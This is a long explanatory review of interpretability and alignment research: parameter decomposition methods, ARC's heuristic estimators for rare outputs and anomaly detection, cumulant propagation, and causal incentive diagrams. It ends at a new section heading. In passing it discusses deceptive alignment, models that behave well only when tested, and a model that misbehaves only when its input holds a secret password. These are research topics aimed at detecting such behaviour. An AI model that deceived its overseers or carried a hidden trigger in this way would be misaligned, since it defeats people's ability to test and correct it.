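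The decomposition reproduces the model reasonably well but not exactly. The model's loss was 2.71. With all the pieces it was 2.72, and with only the important ones it was between 2.94 and 3.02, a loss the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25, far too large to count as the same behaviour. The decomposition clearly falls short of allowing pieces to be removed in any combination, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

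It also provides little evidence that the model computes in superposition. The 24 matrices have a combined rank of at most 18,432, so one could split them into that many pieces without overlap. VPD used only about 10,000, so the total does not show that the model has more mechanisms than dimensions. Some individual matrices could still exceed their own limit. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that some pieces combined two unrelated computations, so the count may be too low.

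VPD was useful for studying attention, where other methods struggle with computations spread over several heads. For example, the model tends to attend to the previous token, which researchers would usually attribute to a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of pieces that produced this behaviour across several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing almost any other piece of the same kind had little effect. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and they describe this edit as a proof of concept.

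### Comparisons with transcoders

The usual alternative is a transcoder, a separate network that imitates a feed-forward layer with only a few of its features active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method in its standard way, VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to imitate individual layers. VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this lead disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives. VPD still held up better than transcoders when they evaluated it on an objective it had not been trained for.

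VPD's advantage over transcoders was clearer when more parts were available. Transcoders used nearly all the extra capacity, often by splitting a broad feature into several narrow ones. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, even with eight times as many available. This makes it more plausible that VPD finds parts that belong to the network, because the number it used depended little on the number the researchers allowed.

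Transcoders may also be a weak baseline. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), transcoders distorted the models' predictions substantially more than any version built from the models' own neurons. Comparing VPD with a small selection of neurons would therefore be a harder test.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a different method to the largest models so far. Their paper, *Weights Read and Write Features*, introduced activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which ties each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations. They trained it to reproduce the matrix's own output, which avoids backpropagating through all the later layers. They applied it to one matrix in each of three models and compared it with VPD and a version of a transcoder.

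The table shows how often an AI judge picked out the odd one among five examples, four of which activated the same piece and one a different piece. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder version | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were no better than chance for interpretation or editing. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the ASPD pieces most closely tied to a feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder version and 0.9 times for VPD.

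These comparisons probably understate what VPD can do, because Cao and colleagues ran it on single matrices, while its developers had designed and tuned it for a whole model. But adding ASPD's local learning signal improved VPD's interpretability scores only slightly. On the larger models, those scores also stayed near chance under a stricter rule for when a piece counts as active, even though this rule filters out spurious activations and so should favour VPD. VPD has therefore not been shown to work beyond the small model its developers used.

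ASPD does not consistently outperform transcoders. It did much better at interpretability on the Gemma matrix, but the transcoder version did slightly better on Qwen and was better for editing Gemma. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach.

ASPD also does not require that unused pieces be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested objectives that enforce this and found mixed or negative effects. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small and recovered parts of a well-known circuit that identifies which person a sentence refers to. In Qwen-3-8B they decomposed only one attention matrix, so nobody has yet used parameter decomposition to explain how a model of that size works as a whole.

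Researchers also lacked a good way to check these methods, because the task with 100 functions and 50 neurons did not produce the intended superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim intend to use their fourth-power network instead. Its codewords are known, so a decomposition that failed to find them would clearly be wrong.

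## Heuristic explanations: estimating rare outputs and detecting odd mechanisms

ARC's heuristic explanations have to give good estimates of what a network will do, but unlike the pieces that parameter decomposition produces, they don't have to make sense to a person.

### The presumption of independence

ARC began with the way mathematicians estimate things they cannot prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but we can estimate how many there are below a million.

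1. A number close to x is prime with probability of about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. It is extremely hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime. If we know nothing about how the two events are related, we presume that they are independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln x)².
3. Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.
4. We then look for reasons why the events might be related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 and larger primes pulls the other way. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by 32 percent, to about 8,250.

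The true number is 8,169. But if we apply the first three steps to x and x + 1, we also get about 6,250 pairs. There is only one such pair (2 and 3), because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The presumption of independence gives a best guess based on the relationships we have noticed so far, and noticing another one can completely change that guess.

The same thing happens in computations. Christiano and colleagues describe a small logic circuit with three random input bits. If we treat the inputs to every gate as independent, we estimate that the output is 1 with probability 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 0.25. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

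They wanted a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess. They listed six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but knew of no procedure that had all six.

A simple case shows why this is difficult. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. We haven't calculated the covariance between X and Z, so we presume it is 0. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then −1.2, which is impossible because squares can't be negative. Here we can fix the problem by guessing 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance. For relationships among larger groups of variables, Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix that avoided an exponential increase in computing time.

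Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse if someone selects them to mislead, so an estimate can be trusted only as far as the process that chose the arguments. For example, if a sum has many positive and negative terms, a person who points out only the positive ones will push the estimate too high without saying anything false.

ARC hopes to use heuristic explanations to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in testing, and to flag inputs on which a model's output looks good but has an unusual cause. Researchers have made much more progress on estimating probabilities.

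### Four ways to estimate a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the first use on one-, two- and four-layer transformers. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from a fixed distribution, such as random hexadecimal characters or random pieces of Spanish text. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction.

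To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs (2³²) from each of eight distributions. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use about 65,536 model calls (2¹⁶). With that many random inputs, even the most common target would appear only 0.66 times on average.

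Two of the four methods use importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. It draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the target output is more common, and then corrects for the change. For example, if an input that produces the target output is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, it counts as a thousandth of a hit.

- Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to work out which tokens at each position raise the target's score, and draws those tokens more often. It treats each position separately.
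- Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score. This lets it find combinations of tokens that work together. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from a method for finding jailbreaks.

The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from it, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target.

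- Gaussian logit difference (GLD) measures the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and assumes that the gap follows a bell curve. Wu and Hilton included it as a simple baseline.
- Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) comes from ARC's theory. It records the model's final activations on 65,536 inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that matters especially for the target and one containing everything else. It then presumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. A sorting trick makes it unnecessary to check every pair.

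For example, suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each part is that high on one input in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the target appears on one input in 100 million, so 65,536 random inputs would almost certainly miss it. But about 6.6 of those inputs would have a high first part and about 6.6 a high second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 43 synthetic hits out of 4.3 billion, which is the right probability. If the parts tend to be high together, however, the estimate will be too low.

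### Importance sampling wins the first comparison

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The loss is infinite if the estimate is zero, as many were. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates from each method with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, and scored each token using a curve fitted to the others.

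The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The constant is the best single guess for all tokens, and it represents ordinary random sampling.

| Method | Origin | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Random sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | Simple baseline | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | Presumption of independence | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | Importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
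| MHIS | Importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat QLD at every model size. QLD beat the constant and the bell curve, but by less in the larger models. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than its budget allowed, it improved and then levelled off, still behind the importance samplers. The main problem was therefore that the two parts of the activations were not independent.

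The compute budgets were less equal than they look, though, because an importance sampler needs a new set of model calls for every target, while QLD can use the same 65,536 calls for all 256 targets. For a developer who wants to check many outputs, QLD requires far fewer model calls.

### A rerun reverses the ranking

The fitted curve is a bigger problem for this comparison, because a developer who wants to estimate an unknown probability has no true values to fit a curve to. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the experiment without the curve. It also fixed a bug in the routine that chooses QLD's direction, which improved QLD's results. Wu and Hilton had reported minor bugs in that routine but did not expect them to matter.

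Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. The table shows their average results when underestimates and overestimates count about equally. These values cannot be compared with those in the previous table.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
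| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

QLD now beat both importance samplers on average at every size, and in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. With a heavier penalty for underestimates, its average loss was less than a hundredth of theirs.

The importance samplers did badly largely because they often failed to find any input that produced the target, and returned zero. The scoring penalizes these failures somewhat too heavily, because a developer who gets zero can tell that the search failed and could report a small default value instead, without knowing the true probability. Parulekar and Liu also changed the code, the loss and the use of the fitted curve together, so the table does not show how much each change contributed. Still, their setup is closer to real use than the original, and their results are good evidence that Wu and Hilton's ranking depended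 on information a developer would not have.

QLD has a different weakness. It tends to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures might accept this, but it would cause many false alarms in other uses.

The last method in the table, GA-AMLS, is Parulekar and Liu's own. It adapts a technique from rare-event simulation to a network's activations. It starts with 2,000 activations and keeps the 40 percent that come closest to producing the target. It copies these to restore the original number, moves the copies at random without letting any fall below the threshold for being kept, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so an estimate of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

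When both kinds of error counted about equally, GA-AMLS clearly beat QLD in the one-layer and four-layer models and was slightly ahead in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for more, QLD won at every size because it tends to overestimate. GA-AMLS needs more compute than QLD, and it still relies partly on the presumption of independence, because it treats the coordinates of the activations as independent when modeling typical activations. But its central idea does not come from ARC's theory, and its results show that QLD's advantage over importance sampling does not extend to standard statistical methods in general.

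All these results come from models with at most four layers, on inputs made of unrelated tokens. A developer worried about one particular token could block it. Neither study tested the more important failures, which involve long responses or sequences of actions.

### Searching for bad inputs and forecasting from outputs

Developers usually look for rare failures by red-teaming, which means searching for inputs that cause them. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling does the same search and adds a correction for how likely each input was. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate therefore amounts to training it on the bad inputs found, as developers already do in adversarial training. With a method like QLD, developers could in principle train a model to lower its estimate without ever finding a bad input.

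Estimating the probability of rare outputs would matter most when bad inputs are very hard to find. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can estimate that output's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output bits as random. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password, such an input is similarly hard to find.

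QLD would probably fail on the password too. It relies on activations from sampled inputs, so if the password activates something that was inactive in every sample, recombining those samples is unlikely to reveal it. Under ARC's more recent account, a mechanistic estimate can't assume that a correlation seen in sampled activations holds in general, which rules out this kind of reasoning. ARC's newer estimators work from the weights instead, starting with networks whose weights are random.

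Another approach forecasts rare behaviour from a model's outputs alone. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, Jones and colleagues (2025) start with the probability that a given query produces the behaviour, measured over repeated samples of the model's answer. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows from a small test set to the number of queries a deployed model receives. For example, a developer might measure this probability for 1,000 queries and forecast how high it will be for the worst query in a million.

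We can't say whether this is more accurate than QLD, because the two methods estimate different things. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk posed by a large number of queries, while QLD estimates how often random inputs lead to one fixed output. The forecast is closer to what a developer needs to know before releasing a model, and it requires no theory of the model's internals. But it assumes that the worst queries in deployment will continue the trend in the test set. A password that no test query resembles would break that assumption, so there is still a need for ARC's approach, though QLD does not meet it.

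### Detecting a good output with an unusual cause

The second use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means explaining why a model normally gives good outputs, then checking whether the same explanation accounts for a good output on a new input.

ARC's vault can illustrate how this might work. Suppose a model predicts what three cameras will show, the diamond is present half the time, and each camera is correct 99 percent of the time. If we presume the cameras are independent, we would expect all three to show the diamond one time in eight. They actually do so about 48.5 percent of the time, because the diamond's presence affects all three cameras.

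Now suppose the model predicts that a thief will take the diamond and feed a false picture to every camera. All three cameras will again show the diamond. But under the usual explanation, if the diamond is gone, all three would show it only once in a million cases, so the detector would flag this case.

The example is easy only because it comes with a variable for whether the diamond is present. If researchers could find that variable in a real network, they could read it and would not need an anomaly detector. They also have to decide when two outputs have the same cause. Every new input will look anomalous if the explanation is too detailed, but an explanation that is too broad might cover both a real diamond and a convincing fake.

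A detector would also have to beat a simple method that flags activations far from those on trusted inputs. The simple method might raise an alarm because the vault has new lighting, and miss a theft that produces fairly ordinary activations. A mechanistic detector should get both cases right, and only a test that includes such cases could show whether the theory had helped.

ARC's Mike Winer thinks that a working version would solve both reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. But in June 2026 he wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it tries to understand why models achieve low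 loss.

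## Heuristic explanations: competing with random sampling

Until 2025, ARC sought good estimates of mathematical quantities but had no standard for how good they had to be. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the standard that ARC then adopted. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. ARC now aims to reason from the network's weights instead, and to be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation.

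Anyone can check whether a method meets this standard, and meeting it would help with ARC's original aim of estimating how often a model would fail catastrophically. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the estimates.

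### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that reasoning from a network's structure never has to do worse than sampling. Let θ be the network's parameters, x a random input, and c a second input, called the context, that picks out one of many questions about the network. For every network design there should be an estimator G, and for every θ there should be some advice π, no longer than roughly θ itself, such that for any tolerance ε:

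1. G takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. On average over random contexts, G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
3. G is mechanistic, meaning roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

For example, if ε is 0.01, G can use as much compute as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 outputs.

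The advice describes, in some formal language, structure that G would otherwise miss. If G had only one question to answer, the advice could simply state the answer. Because the context varies, G has an enormous number of questions to answer, and the advice has no room for all the answers.

Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, when a simple argument suggests 50 percent. With so many possible inputs, the difference can't be chance. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on about 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. Given advice to ignore the other 90 bits, G could run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. If G had enough compute for only 512 runs, it would check half the combinations and presume that the rest split evenly. Its expected squared error would be about a quarter of the error from 512 random samples.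 The improvement is modest because there is no further structure to use. This is why the principle claims only that G can match sampling, although ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

Good advice only helps developers if they can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, in which another algorithm follows the training run and builds up the advice as the network learns. This algorithm may take about as long as training does. Even if it doubled the cost of a model, ARC would consider the extra cost small compared with the harm of a catastrophe it helped avoid.

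### What a mechanistic estimate may not assume

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise conjecture. ARC's working definition rules out assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole network or in its parts.

Mike Winer of ARC illustrates the rule with the problem of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers chosen at random, and 520 have an even number of prime factors. A sampler would report 52 percent, which breaks the rule because it assumes that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones.

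A mechanistic estimator could instead presume that each number is equally likely to have an even or an odd number of prime factors, independently of the others. The 1,000 checks are then evidence about only those 1,000 numbers. They include 20 more even cases than expected, so the estimate rises by 20 in 1.07 billion, from 50 percent to 50.000002 percent. If the presumption is right, the true share is typically within about 0.002 percentage points of 50 percent, and the sampler's estimate is much less accurate than the mechanistic one.

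Choosing the 1,000 numbers at random doesn't break the rule. Only the generalisation from them does.

Mathematicians have proved that the even and odd cases balance out in the long run, but not that they are independent. When a presumption like this is wrong, a mechanistic estimate can be very inaccurate. If a network outputs 1 on every input, but the only available argument leads to an estimate of 0 for the average, an estimator that checks 100 inputs will still give an average close to 0. ARC claims that there is always an argument that would explain such a failure, and that the estimator would get the right answer given that argument as advice.

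The rule is so strict because a deceptive model could behave well on every test, and an estimator that generalised from tests would score it well. A mechanistic estimator would have to base a good score on a reason for the behaviour that also applies outside the tests.

### Cumulant propagation through one layer and into the next

ARC's best-developed mechanistic method is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order are the variances and covariances, and the third and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates how each operation in the network changes them, without running the network on any input.

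Consider two neurons, A and B, in the first layer of a network whose inputs are independent and Gaussian. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, using its own weights, so its value before the ReLU is also Gaussian. Suppose the weights give each of these values a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and give the pair a covariance of 0.1.

1. The ReLU sets negative values to zero. The mean of each neuron's output is now 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and its variance is 0.341.
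2. The covariance of the two outputs is a series in the old covariance c. For these neurons it begins c/4 + c²/(4π), which gives 0.0258.
3. A neuron C in the next layer adds the two outputs. Its mean is 0.399 + 0.399 = 0.798, and its variance is 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.0258 = 0.733.
4. C then goes through its own ReLU. If we treat C as Gaussian, its mean after the ReLU is 0.879.

The last answer is about 10 percent too high. C is the sum of two nonnegative numbers, so the ReLU never changes it and the true mean is still 0.798. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would sometimes be negative, so the ReLU would raise its mean. If we also track C's third-order cumulant, which measures how lopsided its distribution is, the estimate improves to about 0.84.

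A two-neuron example is a hard case for the method. In a wide random network, each neuron sums hundreds of outputs with positive and negative weights, so its distribution is much closer to a Gaussian and the low-order cumulants contain nearly all the relevant information.

The simple version of this method keeps only the first term of the series in step 2. This gives a covariance of 0.025, which is 3 percent too low. Using the same term for a neuron's variance, by setting c to 1, gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is 27 percent too low. Covariances between different neurons get smaller in wider networks (a typical correlation at width 256 is about 0.06), so dropping the later terms matters less for them, but the error in the variances stays the same.

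Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by calculating such repeated terms separately. They track cumulants up to order K, and when K is odd they also keep one number that summarises order K+1. When they left out both adjustments, the error stopped falling as networks got wider.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that ARC found these details only because it had made beating random sampling its goal. This is a reason to choose a baseline early. The general algorithm was already three years old, and other researchers had worked out versions that track means and covariances, but ARC learned which errors mattered only when it had to compete with sampling.

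### The result for random networks

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Wu and colleagues studied MLPs with n neurons in each layer and random weights, as in a network before training. They aimed to estimate the average output over Gaussian inputs for a particular set of weights.

One run of such a network takes about n² multiplications per layer. To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling needs 1/ε² runs, so its cost grows as

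n²/ε²

They prove that their best algorithm reaches the same accuracy at a cost that grows as

n/ε²

which is lower by a factor of n. The proof holds the number of layers fixed, averages over random weights and covers polynomial activation functions, which do not include ReLU. The faster rate also requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². At width 256, that means an accuracy for which sampling would need at least roughly 65,000 runs. The theorem ignores constant factors, so it can't say whether the algorithm wins at any particular width.

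Wu and colleagues therefore tested ARC's method on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. With four hidden layers, the best versions needed roughly 10 to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling for the same error, and in some cases more than 100 times fewer. With two hidden layers, they needed about 1,000 times fewer. The researchers also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, a standard technique that spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, so ARC's method also beat this stronger baseline. In sufficiently wide networks, the error fell in proportion to 1/n^K, as the theory predicted.

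The algorithm's main weakness is depth. With eight hidden layers at width 256, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. A conjecture by Wu and colleagues may explain why: the error for a network with L hidden layers is at most proportional to (L/n)^K. Raising K by one would then divide the error by n/L but multiply the compute by about n, while sampling could reduce its own error by the same factor with only n/L times the compute. Each such increase in K therefore reduces the algorithm's large initial lead by a factor of about L. A wider network would restore the lead, but Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit.

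The savings are also measured in arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC says its algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because it made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware. The operation count leaves out redundant calculations that the current code performs but a better implementation could avoid.

The lead over sampling was larger for rare outputs, which were also the focus of ARC's earlier transformer experiments. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that a neuron outputs 1 if its value exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. Using as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require, their algorithm kept the relative error below 30 percent for probabilities around one in 570,000. It continued to beat sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were close to one in 57 million.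 With 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability is below one in 5,695.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates for training. They trained a student network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random teacher network 16 neurons wide, using gradient descent on the estimated loss. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the method lost accuracy as the student's weights became less random. If so, the problem that ARC has to solve next arose even in this very small demonstration.

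ARC has since invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). According to *predicting a network without running*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, the first full phase uses networks with 32 layers and a width of 256, under a strict compute limit. These networks are deep for their width, so contestants can't win by relying on the conditions that suit ARC's published method.

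### Other random problems

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers a second family of problems, which involve estimating the average of a long product. One example is estimating how often a random point is on the positive side of several randomly chosen directions in space. For two directions at right angles, the answer is 25 percent. If the directions overlap slightly, with a dot product of 0.1, it is 26.6 percent. With many directions, these small corrections interact.

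ARC's algorithm multiplies in one condition at a time. After each step it replaces the result with a simpler function, because the calculation would otherwise grow exponentially. The distribution of the remaining conditions is known, so the algorithm can keep the information most likely to affect the final average and discard the rest.

The same approach estimates the number of solutions to a random logic puzzle whose clauses each involve three yes-or-no variables. In most of these problems, ARC roughly matches or beats sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. It is further behind on the permanents of random zero-one matrices. (A permanent is calculated like a determinant, but with every term added.) These results make it less likely that random networks are a lucky special case. But ARC chose problems with a lot of symmetry and no learned parameters, so none of them needs advice.

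### Why trained networks are still out of reach

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the important departures from a Gaussian are low-order, but training can make particular high-order ones important. Suppose ten neurons each output +1 or −1, and training has made their product always equal +1. Any nine of them can behave like independent coin flips, in which case every cumulant involving two to nine different neurons is zero and only the tenth-order one shows the pattern. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 280 quadrillion groups of ten, so an estimator can't check them all and needs advice about which group matters.

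ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the advice after each step of training, which ARC does not yet have. Its leading idea is to find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, and to use that distribution as the advice. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

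The closest attempt concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and gradient descent trains only the second. ARC reported in 2025 that it knew what the advice should contain and believed an algorithm could learn it during training, but was still looking for an efficient way to add up the resulting terms. ARC's blog lists nothing newer than Winer's overview from June 2026, which leaves the general problem of trained networks open.

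ARC wants to follow training as well as study the finished weights, because the weights alone may not be enough to explain a network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the structure form might still be able to describe it.

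Real data are also difficult to handle because the inputs to a chatbot don't follow a known formula. ARC is willing to learn about these inputs from samples and be strictly mechanistic only about the network, because training has optimised the network to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, while nobody has optimised the world that way. This exception seems sensible, but Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the details.

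### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He later published his objections with ARC's support.

The Hadamard conjecture is a difficult case for ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical fact has a fairly short explanation. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture, which is about matrices of +1s and −1s, to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the argument.

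Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network learns from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, which nothing inside the network could explain. An explanation of the model therefore has to rest on some assumed facts. But someone who assumes this one could also assume "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data, which would make the explanation useless for detecting deception.

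He also doubted that a search for explanations would use its compute in the right places. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. A search that rewarded deeper explanations might work out the theory of gravity, which the model doesn't use, and run out of compute before it reached anything related to deception.

In 2026 ARC took the bolder position that everything about a purely computational system needs an explanation. In chess, for instance, an estimator should be able to work out from the rules and the players' networks how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning. ARC can therefore no longer dismiss a failure in such a system by calling the result a brute fact. For models trained on real data, it would accept facts about the world but prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack," to ones like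 "this model always behaves well," which is about as complicated as the model itself.

ARC also thinks it no longer has to decide which facts deserve an explanation. The advice can be about as large as the network and should cover all of the network's learned structure. The estimator handles the unstructured details by using more computation on them when a question requires it.

These replies answer the objections as Matolcsi stated them, but ARC now needs to explain everything a model has learned, not only the parts relevant to deception. The unsolved problem of trained networks would test whether that is possible. A practical objection also remains, which is that if ARC's method has to follow training from the start, a company that keeps building on an old base model might have to train a new one from scratch.

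### ARC's odds and its time limit

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To count as a success, ARC would have to automatically and efficiently find explanations for trained models, including models trained on real-world data, and use those explanations to answer questions about the models' behaviour that sampling can't answer.

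Matolcsi put the chance at roughly zero. He recalled that his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent. That puts Christiano's figure at the low end of what ARC's researchers believed before the change of goal.

Christiano divides the plan into two bets. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds to the second bet, that explaining something a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it. Mathematicians have usually managed both steps by hand, and he hopes that gradient descent can likewise explain what gradient descent has produced. The results on random networks are not evidence for the second bet, because those networks had no learned structure to explain.

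He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including smaller ways it might help, could cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 percent. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability it will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. The most informative result in that time would be an estimator that uses advice gathered during training to match the accuracy of sampling on a small trained network with the same compute.

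## Causal incentive analysis: from diagrams to training objectives

Causal incentive analysis starts from what an agent can observe, what it can affect and what earns it reward, whereas ARC's estimators work from a network's weights.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows never form a loop. The decision node represents the agent's choice, the utility node represents the reward the agent maximises, and the chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow from rain to grass means that rain directly affects the grass, while an arrow from rain to the decision means that the agent observes the rain before choosing.

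*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines several incentives for diagrams with a single decision and shows, with proofs, how to find each one from the arrows alone. One example is a system that predicts university applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this example, race affects which school an applicant attended and the school affects the grade, but gender affects neither.

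- **Value of information.** A variable has this if the agent could do better by observing it before choosing. To check, we add an arrow from the variable to the decision and ask whether the variable could still tell the agent anything about its utility, given its choice and its other observations. The high school passes this check. Gender fails, and so does race, because race affects grades only through the school, which the system already sees.
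- **Response incentive.** A variable has this if every optimal agent would choose differently after some change in the variable. To check, we delete the arrows from useless observations to the decision, then look for a path of forward arrows from the variable to the decision. Race has such a path, through the school.
- **Instrumental control incentive.** A variable has this if the agent's choice can change its utility by way of that variable. To check, we look for a path of forward arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

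Race therefore has a response incentive but no value of information. The best predictor would treat applicants differently because of their race, even though knowing their race would not improve its predictions. If the university hides the school, the response incentive disappears, but race gains value of information, so the system would use a proxy for race if it found one. Some response incentives are desirable, such as responding to a shutdown button.

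A missing path is stronger evidence than a path, because it means no environment that fits the diagram can produce the incentive. If there is a path, some environments produce the incentive and others may not, depending on the numbers. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and the researcher has to know the causal relationships to draw it.

### A recommender that gains by changing its users

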